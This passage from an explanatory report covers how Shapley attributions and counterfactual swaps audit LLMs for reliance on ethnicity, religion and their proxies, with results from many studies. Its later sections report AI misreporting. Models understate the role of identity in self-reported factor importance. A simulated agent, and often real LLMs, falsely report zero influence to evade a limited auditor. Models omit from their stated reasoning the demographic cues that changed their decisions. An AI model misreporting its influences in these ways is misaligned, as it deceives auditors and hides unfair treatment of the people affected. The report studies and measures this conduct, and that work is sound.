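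All of these methods leave the final judgement to a person, who may rely on attributions to make it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether Shapley explanations improve such judgements. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. In each review, they saw a model's score and decided whether the case was a risk. The score came with one of eight versions of Shapley attributions or, in a control condition, no explanation.

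None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional attribution multiplied the odds of reporting greater confidence by 1.58. Marginal attribution multiplied those odds by 1.11, an effect too small to distinguish from none. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system's output more than they should.

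The study covered fraud, credit, income and health risks, and nobody in it was looking for proxies. People auditing for proxies might respond differently, especially if they were trained to interpret the attributions. But conditional attribution, which raised confidence the most, is also the method that would give the health agency's auditor a non-zero figure for ethnicity in both towns.

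## Can Shapley attributions be computed for a large language model?

Suppose the health agency replaces its party-based model with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. In each prompt, the agency describes a resident by ethnicity, religion, party, age and trust in doctors, and asks whether that person would accept a vaccine. An auditor wants to know how much each part of the description contributed to the answer.

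Shapley's formula still applies to large language models, because it needs only a number for every subset of players. With tabular data, the obvious choice is to treat the columns as players and the model's score as the number to explain. With a prompt, the auditor has to choose the players, the number to explain, and what it means for a player to be missing. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) audits LLMs that stand in for consumers and states all three choices with every result.

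### Choosing the players

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The players can be tokens, words, sentences or whole fields of a description, and this choice affects the results. Mohammadi asked LLMs to choose between two flights that differed in price and travel time. For one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the table shows how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, went to the prices and times:

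| Players | Number of players | Median share for prices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Every word | 49 | 19.1% |
| Ten phrases | 10 | 40.8% |
| The four prices and times, and everything else as one player | 5 | 64.7% |

The share rises partly because a phrase containing a price also gets the attribution of the words around the price. When everything else is grouped into one player, the positive and negative contributions inside it cancel out.

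For the vaccine prompt, it is sensible to treat the five fields as players and include the question every time. The question's wording then gets no attribution, but it can still change the answers. In one of Mohammadi's tests, adding four invisible characters raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding "only" before the lower price raised that probability in 347 of 1,024 equivalent wordings, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with several wordings of the question.

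A sentence in the prompt can also have a large effect but a small attribution. Telling Gemma 4 12B "You are a consumer" cut its probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, but the sentence got only about 1% of the total attribution. The attribution is an average that includes prompts with most of the words missing, where the sentence presumably had much less effect. Mohammadi therefore also reports the effect of removing each player from the complete prompt.

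### Choosing the number to explain

If the LLM must answer yes or no, the natural output is the probability of "yes". The auditor can read this directly from a model whose weights are public. It isn't available for many commercial models, so the auditor has to ask the same question many times and count the "yes" answers.

Some systems adjust the model's probabilities before using them, and attributions for the adjusted figures would differ from those for the originals. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated vaccine hesitancy with LLM personas that gave a probability for each of four answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely". They then flattened or sharpened these probabilities to match a real survey. If a persona's probabilities are 10%, 10%, 35% and 45%, and the first two answers count as hesitant, its chance of being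 hesitant is 20% before the adjustment and 33% after flattening with a temperature of 2.

An LLM's free-text answer must be converted to a numerical score before Shapley values can be computed. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks part of the prompt and measures the probability the LLM then assigns to its original answer. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) generates a new answer and measures how similar it is in meaning to the original. Both scores show how much the answer changed, but not in which direction. The auditor might learn that religion changed the LLM's answer about a resident, but not whether it made the LLM more or less likely to predict refusal.

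### Choosing what removal means

To remove a field, the auditor could delete it, write "unknown", insert a special mask token, or put in another value, but each option has drawbacks. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mask token in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and argue that it removes a word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar to the model. But *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that masked inputs often are unfamiliar, which distorts the predictions. In its medical example, masking irrelevant features changes a prediction to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

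The method used to hide text from a model can greatly affect its predictions. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random passages in two ways. Replacing every token with the same average value lowered log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, making the tokens about 5.5 times less probable, whichever passage was hidden. Using blank tokens instead lowered it by only 0.03 nats per token, a reduction in probability of about 3%.

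Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, replace each phrase with a neutral one they choose themselves. They explain the score that FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, gives a sentence about a company's "strong earnings" this quarter. The score is 0.94 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Their neutral version leaves out "strong", replaces "earnings" with "financial statement", and scores −0.04. The attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the mention of the quarter, which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

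Chen and Guo also prove that a word's attribution can't be negative if the word never lowers the score relative to its replacement, whatever the rest of the text. This guarantee is useful when there is an obvious neutral phrase to use as the replacement, but no ethnicity or religion is neutral. Using "white" as the replacement would give every white resident an ethnicity attribution of zero, just as Barach's male baseline gives men an attribution of zero for being male.

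Another option is to average over many replacements. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), a missing token keeps its place in the prompt but can take any value in the vocabulary. The auditor could replace a whole field with values drawn from survey records, as marginal attribution does with tabular data.

The best way to remove information may depend on the task. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared deleting private details from prompts with replacing them. Using made-up values did more harm than deletion for some kinds of request, but replacement worked better when users wanted empathy or help with structure.

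### The LLM can guess what is missing

If the auditor deletes a resident's ethnicity, the LLM can still infer it from religion, a name or a dialect. A model with fixed columns doesn't have this problem. Mohammadi notes that models can infer missing information from the remaining words. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that an ambiguous prompt doesn't give the LLM enough information to fill in unstated variables correctly, so its answers can reflect confounded relationships.

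A made-up example shows how such guesses would affect attributions. Suppose the LLM's answer depends only on whether it infers that the resident is Asian American, and its probability of "yes" is 0.80 if so and 0.60 if not. In the PRRI survey, 6% of adults and 90% of Hindus were Asian American or Pacific Islander. The auditor wants to explain the answer for a Hindu Asian American, with ethnicity and religion as the players. If the LLM is given neither, assume it uses the 6% population share, which makes its probability of "yes" 0.612.

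| How the auditor removes ethnicity | Output with only religion known | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a replacement from the population | 0.612 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Deletes it, and the LLM infers a 90% chance | 0.780 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Deletes it, and the LLM assumes all Hindus are Asian American | 0.800 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The first row is a marginal attribution and the second is a conditional one. The third is neither, because the LLM's guess is a stereotype that doesn't match the population. An auditor who deletes fields usually doesn't know what the LLM infers about them, so they don't know which of these quantities the attributions measure.

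Deletion can also make reliance look much smaller than it is. In the last two rows, deleting ethnicity from the full description changes the output by at most 0.02, but replacing "Asian American" with "white" would change it by 0.20.

Some indirect evidence suggests that LLMs' guesses follow real correlations. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing a persona's attributes. Attributes chosen with the help of the LLM's internal representations predicted survey answers no better than those chosen from human survey data. The paper describes this as a first sign that the correlations in the LLM resemble those in the data, but this result does not show that an LLM would guess a particular resident's ethnicity correctly.

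Writing "ethnicity: unknown" wouldn't stop the LLM from guessing either, and might suggest that the resident had refused to answer. Drawing a replacement value overwrites the field but leaves any other clues in place. A resident might then be listed with a common Indian first name and a white ethnicity, and we can't be sure which clue the LLM would follow.

Studies of LLM bias use many such clues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that direct and indirect clues to race and ethnicity activate stereotype-related features inside LLMs unevenly. *DAIQ* (2025) examines whether LLMs infer demographics from the style of a seemingly neutral question and adjust their answers accordingly. The auditor could treat the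 ethnicity field, the name and the dialect as a single player and replace them together, but would then get only one attribution for all three combined.

### The cost of an exact calculation

With five fields, each present or missing, there are $2^5 = 32$ versions of the prompt. If the auditor can't read the probabilities and instead collects 20 answers to each version, the calculation takes 640 calls to the LLM. With twelve fields, there are 4,096 versions and 81,920 calls. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses personas with 34 background variables, which would give more than 17 billion versions of the prompt.

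Replacing missing fields with values drawn from a population doesn't require extra calls, because each of the 20 calls can use a new draw.

Twenty answers per version may not be enough, however. If about half of the answers are "yes", the standard error for one version is 11 percentage points. With five fields, each attribution is a weighted sum of all 32 averages. If $p$ is the share of "yes" answers and $m$ is the number of answers per version, the standard error of an attribution is

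$$\sqrt{\frac{0.213\,p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 20$, the error is about 5 points, so the auditor couldn't reliably distinguish an attribution of 5 points from zero. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 530 answers per version, or 17,000 calls. If the model's weights were public, the auditor could read the 32 probabilities directly and avoid this error.

### Which Shapley properties survive random answers?

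Naudot and colleagues examined whether the Shapley axioms still hold when an LLM's answers vary from one call to the next. One of the four methods they considered, the sliding window, computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, with all the others present.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a new answer whenever the formula needs a version | No | Yes | Yes |
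| Store one result for each version and reuse it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Remove one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails in the first row because its proof relies on terms cancelling. When we add up the attributions, every version of the prompt except the full and empty ones appears with both positive and negative signs, but these terms generally don't cancel if each appearance uses a new random answer. Storing and reusing each version's result fixes this and reduces the number of calls from 160 (32 for each of the five fields) to 32.

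The "yes" entries for null players mean only that a field gets zero if adding it never changes any observed result. With random answers, some results will usually differ by chance after an irrelevant field is added, so the field can get an attribution of several points. Storing the results doesn't prevent this, because the results with and without the field still come from separate random answers. Naudot and colleagues also warn that stored answers can make an LLM seem less random than it is in use.

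They tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, with prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They compared each method's attributions with those from the first row. Storing results gave the most consistent agreement. Removing one symptom at a time took much less computation but was less consistent, and using a window of three symptoms fell in between. The first row's attributions were themselves random, so perfect agreement wasn't possible.

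### Using fewer prompts

Mohammadi used about 50,000 prompts to sample 1,000 random orders for the 49 words and line breaks in the flight question. SPEX and its successor need fewer prompts because they assume that a few combinations of words account for most of the output.

Kang and colleagues use the example of a review that says, "Her acting never fails to impress." Removing "never" turns a positive score negative. Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive attributions, which hides that the two words work as a pair. Their method, SPEX, chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It can then identify the important combinations from a limited number of prompts, even with about 1,000 features.

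SPEX still needs about 20,000 prompts for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to roughly a tenth. Their method works as follows:

1. Mask random parts of the prompt and record the LLM's output each time.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which parts were present.
3. Extract the most important combinations from the trees. About 200 were enough in two of their tests.
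4. Calculate Shapley values from those combinations with a formula.

Boosted trees suit this task because important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that are also important. Butler and colleagues found that this pattern held more than 80% of the time in 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task.

They also tested how well the trees' predictions matched the model on 1,000 new masked versions of each input. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a linear model that scored each feature separately. By the same measure, SHAP could do worse than always predicting the average output. This is consistent with efficiency, which concerns only the full prompt.

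Butler and colleagues used $8n\log_2 n$ masked versions in their largest tests, where $n$ is the number of features in the input. For twelve fields, that would be about 344 versions. At 20 answers per version, this would take about 6,900 calls, compared with 81,920 for every possible version. But they tested inputs with at least 60 features, so we don't know how well the formula would work for twelve. For five fields, it gives 93 versions, which is more than the 32 that exist.

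### When the attributions describe another model

ProxySPEX computes attributions from boosted trees that stand in for the LLM, so the attributions are only as good as the trees' predictions of the LLM's outputs. Other methods also use a stand-in but don't check how closely it matches the LLM.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly, but for a nearest-neighbour model rather than for the LLM itself. For each token in the LLM's answer, the method looks in the source text for tokens that follow similar wording. A source token gets a positive attribution if it helps these neighbours predict the answer's token correctly. The method works well for finding the source of a quoted fact. On 1,319 questions with marked sources, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time using Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal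 representations.

The nearest-neighbour method wouldn't work for the vaccine prompt. If the LLM answers "yes" and that word appears nowhere in the description, the nearest neighbours can never predict it. Every field would then get an attribution of zero, even if the LLM based its answer entirely on ethnicity.

An auditor could also collect the LLM's answers for thousands of residents, fit a logistic regression to them, and run SHAP on the regression, but the attributions would explain the regression, which can differ from the LLM. Suppose the two parties are the same size, half of the residents in each are Hispanic, and being Hispanic raises the LLM's probability of "yes" by 20 points for Democrats and lowers it by 20 points for Republicans. A regression without interactions would give ethnicity a weight of about zero. Ethnicity's SHAP values would then also be about zero, which is correct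 for the regression, although changing any resident's ethnicity would shift the LLM's probability by 20 points.

A study of LLMs may even compute SHAP values without using any LLM outputs. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) used people's ratings of texts for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. They asked five LLMs to predict how someone with given demographics would rate each text. Their SHAP values, however, came from a logistic regression that predicted the human ratings from the raters' demographics.

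Kamruzzaman and colleagues then checked whether the attributes with the largest SHAP values were also the most helpful ones to include in a prompt. Their 25 correlations, one for each combination of five LLMs and five tasks, ranged from −0.595 to 0.571, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that there is no relationship, because ten of the correlations compared only five attributes, and with so few, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be significant. Still, the results don't support assuming that attributes that matter in human ratings matter equally to an LLM.

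The researchers also tested every combination of attributes in the prompt. The toxicity data had eight attributes, which gave 256 combinations, including the prompt with none. A Shapley calculation needs this full set. The researchers scored agreement with human ratings instead of the LLM's output, so Shapley values from their scores would show which attributes improve agreement. For Mistral, agreement rose from 0.276 with no demographics to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the LLMs did best with all eight attributes.

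### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers already use LLM personas to study vaccine hesitancy. Hou and colleagues created 100 personas using demographic data from a US survey with 13 million responses. In each simulated week, the personas read news, official policy and one another's posts, wrote posts of their own, and stated their attitude to vaccination.

Hou and colleagues varied the news and the policy. The policies were a payment, an ambassador programme and a mandate, each in a weak and a strong form. The researchers usually ran the simulation for 20 weeks, five times per policy, and compared hesitancy with and without the policy. Strong policies generally reduced hesitancy more than weak ones. This comparison measures a policy's effect, but not how much the personas' answers depended on their demographics. The researchers also found that some answers did not match the personas'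 demographic profiles.

Shapley values for five demographic fields could be computed, but it would take a lot of computation. The personas read each other's posts, so removing a field from one persona would also change other personas' answers, and each of the 32 combinations of fields would need its own simulation. Running each simulation five times, with 100 personas over 20 weeks, would take 320,000 attitude answers, not counting the reading and posting.

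*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) used a comparison that takes less computation. It asked LLMs questions from the World Values Survey with and without a persona made up of eight demographic attributes. The difference in answers measures the combined effect of all eight, which is the total that Shapley values would divide among them. Dividing it would require testing personas with each of the other 254 subsets of the attributes.

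Even exact attributions for a persona might be a poor guide to real people. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) tested personas on questions about personal finance from a European survey of older people. Personas based only on demographics gave answers too close to the population average. They reproduced the finding that risk tolerance, long-term thinking and knowledge of retirement planning each predict retirement savings, but not the interaction among the three. Only personas that also included a real respondent's other survey answers reproduced that interaction.

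## What do proxy audits of large language models find, and how do attributions compare?

Most bias audits of LLMs use counterfactual swaps rather than Shapley values. A swap needs only two versions of each prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), for example, tests for gender bias in LLMs that sort emergency patients by urgency. It swaps the gender and first name in 9,346 patient descriptions and leaves the clinical details unchanged. It excludes complaints for which the swap would make no medical sense, such as those related to pregnancy.

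Some models react to almost any change in the text, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily show bias. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that retrieve job applicants' résumés could be about as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) therefore compares adding "White" or "Black" to a text with adding a placebo, the irrelevant word "standing", in the same place. Across five models, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.025 for "White" and 0.102 for "Black", and fell by 0.008 for "standing". Both race labels changed the score more than "standing" did, though other neutral words might have had larger effects.

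The detail may also be relevant to the decision. An LLM that gives higher priority to a patient with a dusty job may be responding to a real health risk. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by telling the model to consider only clinical severity and to ignore race, insurance and housing. Any shift then departs from the instructions, but the audit can't show how much weight these details deserve.

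*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changes the gender, job role or education of simulated survey respondents and compares the shift in their answers with group differences among 263 humans. The shift and the human differences aren't fully comparable, because people with and without a degree also differ in other ways, while the swap changes only the degree.

### Measuring reliance against the evidence

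Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, set up a task in which they knew how much each field should matter. An LLM reads about two simulated patients and chooses which to treat first. In the main version, each patient has twelve numeric fields with medical-sounding names. Eight "task fields" always affect the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentions. The researchers control whether the proxies add to the true risk or have no effect on it.

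The audit measures reliance on all four proxies together:

1. Choose a pair of patients and call the one with the higher true risk the target.
2. Give the target the proxy values they would have as a member of group 0, and then those they would have as a member of group 1. Leave the task fields and the other patient alone.
3. Show the LLM both versions, once with the target first and once with the target second.
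4. Calculate how much more often the LLM chooses the target in the group 1 version, and average over 99 pairs.

Let $q_p(a)$ be the share of the two presentation orders in which the LLM chooses the target of pair $p$ when the target has group $a$'s proxy values. With $n$ pairs,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\bigl(q_p(1)-q_p(0)\bigr)$$

A reliance of 20 percentage points means that giving patients group 1's proxy values made the LLM 20 points more likely to choose them.

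The researchers then apply the same swap to two references. One is the true rule, which always chooses the patient with the higher true risk. The other is a Bayesian linear regression, a statistical model that starts with a rough assumption about the weights and updates it from data. It is fitted to the same 80 example patients and risk scores that appear in the LLM's prompt. The true rule shows how much reliance would be right with full information, and the regression shows how much the 80 examples support. The regression has an advantage over the LLM because it is built on the assumption that risk is a weighted sum of the fields and is given the noise level of the scores.

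### The same reliance on useless and useful proxies

Wu and Xiao tested four LLMs with proxies of four strengths. The table shows reliance in percentage points when the proxies had neutral, medical-sounding names.

| | Worthless | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Regression | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
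| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

All four LLMs relied heavily on worthless proxies, and their reliance hardly changed as the proxies became useful. The researchers fitted a line relating each LLM's reliance to the regression's. A slope of 1 means the LLM adjusted as much as the regression did, and a slope of 0 means it didn't adjust at all. The average slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. GPT's answers varied from run to run, and two repeat runs gave a slope of 0.28 and a reliance on worthless proxies of 21 points instead of 29.

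A swap alone would have missed this problem. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points with worthless proxies, all of it excess, and 21 points with strong ones, which was close to what the examples supported. An auditor who saw only the two figures would think the model was behaving about equally well in both cases.

The results may reflect how LLMs read columns of numbers more than how they treat group-linked fields in particular. With worthless proxies, the LLMs misranked 30% to 38% of pairs, compared with 2% for the regression. Without any examples, they misranked 34% to 36%, so they seem to have learned very little from the 80 example patients. An LLM that simply favoured the patient with the bigger numbers would show the same reliance whatever the proxies predicted. In a six-field version where the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, Claude made almost no errors and showed zero reliance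 on the proxies.

The study had no worthless field unrelated to the hidden group, so we can't tell whether the LLMs would have misused such a field just as much. Either way, the patient group with higher proxy values gets priority without being at higher risk.

An auditor can't infer reliance from accuracy. In one comparison, Claude ranked the same six-field pairs with two different sets of examples. It ranked 27% of pairs wrongly with the first set and 26% with the second, but its reliance was 10 points with the first and −8 with the second.

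### Ordered labels and field names

To test whether the LLMs were responding to bigger numbers, Wu and Xiao divided the values of each worthless proxy into four ranges. They labelled the ranges either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, but only the first showed the order of the ranges.

| Model | Ordered labels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
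|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |

All four models relied more on ordered labels than on arbitrary codes, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Order can't fully explain this reliance, because Qwen still showed about 10 points of reliance on the arbitrary codes. The researchers recommend that auditors try the same relabelling on ordered fields that correlate with group membership, such as income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores.

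Field names also affected reliance. When the prompt had no examples, giving worthless proxies social names such as "community health index" reduced it by 7 to 21 points. LLMs may have learned to be cautious about such fields, but a high community health index also sounds like a sign of lower need. With 80 examples in the prompt, reliance on the socially named proxies was 17 to 26 points.

### Real patient records

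Wu and Xiao also tested Claude on records of diabetes patients from US hospitals, asking it which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. Clinical fields determined the risk score. The patient's insurer and source of admission had no bearing on the score but served as proxies for race, which the prompt didn't mention. The swap replaced these two categories with ones drawn from the pattern for the other racial group.

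Across 1,200 pairs, the swap changed Claude's choices by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the regression. This doesn't show that Claude ignores insurance, because the new categories were the same as the old ones for 821 of the targets, and the swap changed the researchers' insurance indicator in only 42 cases. That indicator marks patients who are on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or pay for their own care.

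The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which they switched every target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, and changed the risk scores in the examples so that Medicaid signaled higher risk. Switching the insurer moved the true rule's choices by 10.4 points and Claude's by 40.3. Claude can therefore use the insurance field, and in this test it used the field almost four times as much as the rule did. But the researchers don't report the same switch with examples in which insurance had no bearing on risk, so we don't know how much of the 40.3 points came from the examples and how much from the way Claude already responds to the word "Medicaid".

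### How a swap differs from a Shapley attribution

The audit swaps all the proxies together from one group's values to another's and measures how the output changes for the same patient, with every other field present. A grouped Shapley attribution would also treat the proxies as a unit, but it would compare the patient with the background data and average the effect over prompts with other fields missing as well as the full prompt.

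Suppose an LLM gives a patient a 0.80 chance of priority if they live in a poor neighbourhood, are on Medicaid, or both, and a 0.40 chance otherwise. Half of all patients have both characteristics and half have neither. For a patient with both, the two methods give:

| Method | Neighbourhood | Insurer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual swap | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Marginal attribution | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

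Swapping either field alone has no effect, because the other is enough to keep the chance at 0.80. An auditor who swapped fields one at a time would wrongly conclude that the LLM used neither. Attributions avoid this mistake because they also count what each field adds when the other is missing. Swapping both fields at once also avoids it, but the auditor would have to suspect both already.

The joint attribution is half the size of the joint swap because it is measured from the average chance of 0.60. A patient with neither characteristic gets a joint attribution of −0.20, so the two patients' attributions differ by 0.40, the same as the joint swap.

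For Wu and Xiao's task, Shapley attributions could show which of the four proxies an LLM used most and how much it used each clinical field. The swap gives only one figure for all the proxies. But attributions require prompts with missing or mismatched fields, and many more versions of each patient's description. Treating the proxies as one player and the eight task fields as separate players would require 512 versions, compared with two for the swap.

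Neither method shows whether the reliance is warranted, just as attributions couldn't distinguish the health agency's two towns. An auditor needs a reference to judge that, and either method can be used with one. Computing Shapley values for both the LLM and the regression would show whether the LLM also misjudged the task fields, which would help test whether it simply favours bigger numbers.

A model's reliance on a field may be unacceptable even when it matches the reference. Wu and Xiao stress that their audit measures how much a field predicts, not whether using it is fair or lawful. A hospital might decide not to use insurance to set priorities even if insurance predicts risk.

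No published study appears to have compared Shapley attributions and swaps on the same LLM's decisions. The closest is Barach's hiring audit, in which attribution shares poorly predicted which decisions a swap would change. Its models were logistic regressions, so the result may not apply to LLMs.

### Asking the model what it used

An LLM can also simply say what influenced its answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to answer questions and rate the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each factor up to three times and recorded how often the answer changed. If $p_j$ is the reported importance of factor $j$, $\hat D_j$ is the share of replacements that changed the answer, and there are $m$ factors, the report's score is

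$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-\hat D_j)^2$$

A perfect report scores 1. The average score was 0.97 for maths problems and 0.71 for BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. On BBQ, models often gave too little importance to identity.

In one example, Helen does badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John does well. Asked who is good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John.

| Factor | Reported importance | Did replacing it change the answer? |
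|---|---|---|
| Identity, including gender | 0.0 | Yes |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | No |
| Context | 0.7 | No |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | Yes |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as the model hiding the role of gender, but it may not be, because their method for BBQ swaps the identities of the two people. If the swapped version said that Helen did well and John did badly, the correct answer would change to Helen, so a changed answer would show only that the model had read the text.

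Some of the other changes may be differences in wording, because the researchers used a shorter prompt for the altered questions and required answers to match exactly after minor clean-up. In another example, a model said that the text didn't provide the answer. Altering any one of ten paragraphs seemed to change this response, but the model may have said the same thing in other words.

Their main argument doesn't depend on these examples. If an auditor with limited time mostly checks the factors that a model reports as important, the model can avoid being caught by reporting that a factor had no influence. In a simulation, an agent that maximised its expected score falsely reported zero importance for 37% of factors. When the auditor assigned 10% of the checks regardless of what the agent reported, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

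Real LLMs usually chose the same evasive strategy when the prompt listed the expected reward for each option, but chose it much less often when they had to work out the rewards themselves. It would therefore be sensible for a discrimination audit to test ethnicity, religion and their likely proxies every time, regardless of the model's statements about them.

Replacing one factor at a time takes at most 30 altered prompts for a question with ten factors, while computing exact Shapley values takes up to 1,024. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing single factors misses interactions. It would miss the interaction for the patient in the poor neighbourhood who is also on Medicaid, so an LLM that truthfully reported both fields as important would get a low score.

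### Training models to report their influences

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether LLMs report when a user's suggestion has influenced their answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer, but gave it at most once in four tries without the suggestion. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50. It averages the share of influential suggestions that a model reports as influential and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't.

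Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited the user in only 1% to 31% of the cases where the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

The researchers then developed a training method called CREDIT, which takes a model's own answer, reruns the question four times without the suggestion, and rewrites the answer's last line to say correctly whether the suggestion was influential. The model then trains on the corrected answers. Four smaller open models reached a balanced accuracy between 0.85 and 0.90. Training one of them to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning instead was much less useful, because its balanced accuracy was 0.74 there but still 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

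The researchers tested CREDIT on sources of information such as suggestions, retrieved passages and search results, so it might not work for ethnicity or its proxies. Even among the tested sources, the ability to report influence transferred only partly. A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search tools and similar sources, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. CREDIT also requires a "correct" answer about influence for every training example, which the researchers obtained by removing the suggestion. They warn that users may put too much trust in a statement that the model relied on nothing, and recommend also rerunning the model when the stakes are high.

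### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that checking this reasoning for mentions of race or religion can fail completely as an audit. They asked models whether to interview job applicants and changed the names on the résumés to signal race and gender. Their prompts also included instructions not to discriminate.

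With short, simple prompts, the models treated applicants almost equally across race and gender. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' reasons. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't mention demographics in any of those cases.

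Context can also affect attributions. A Shapley calculation on the short prompt would probably have given race almost no credit, although the same model used race once the prompt included the company's details. An auditor should therefore use prompts as close as possible to the employer's.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such biases. One LLM reads about 30 applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the decisions. For each characteristic, the software writes two versions of many applications, with and without it, and tests whether the decisions differ. It reports the characteristic as an unmentioned bias if the audited model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

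The audit tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than for those with a majority religion. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

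The effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues call these lower bounds because their statistical tests are strict. Such tests miss some small effects, but reporting only the differences that pass tends to exaggerate their size. Rewriting the applications can also change more than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested characteristics, but one example that passed gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation.

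The method can find influences that Shapley attributions for words or fields would probably miss. For example, some models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Tone is spread across the whole text, so Shapley attributions would divide its effect among many words unless the auditor thought to treat tone as a separate feature.

### Evidence from inside the model

Swaps and attributions can both show that a detail affected an LLM's decision, but not whether the LLM treated it as a sign of race. For example, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Race could explain this, but so could differences in the colleges' prestige or in the subjects they are known for.

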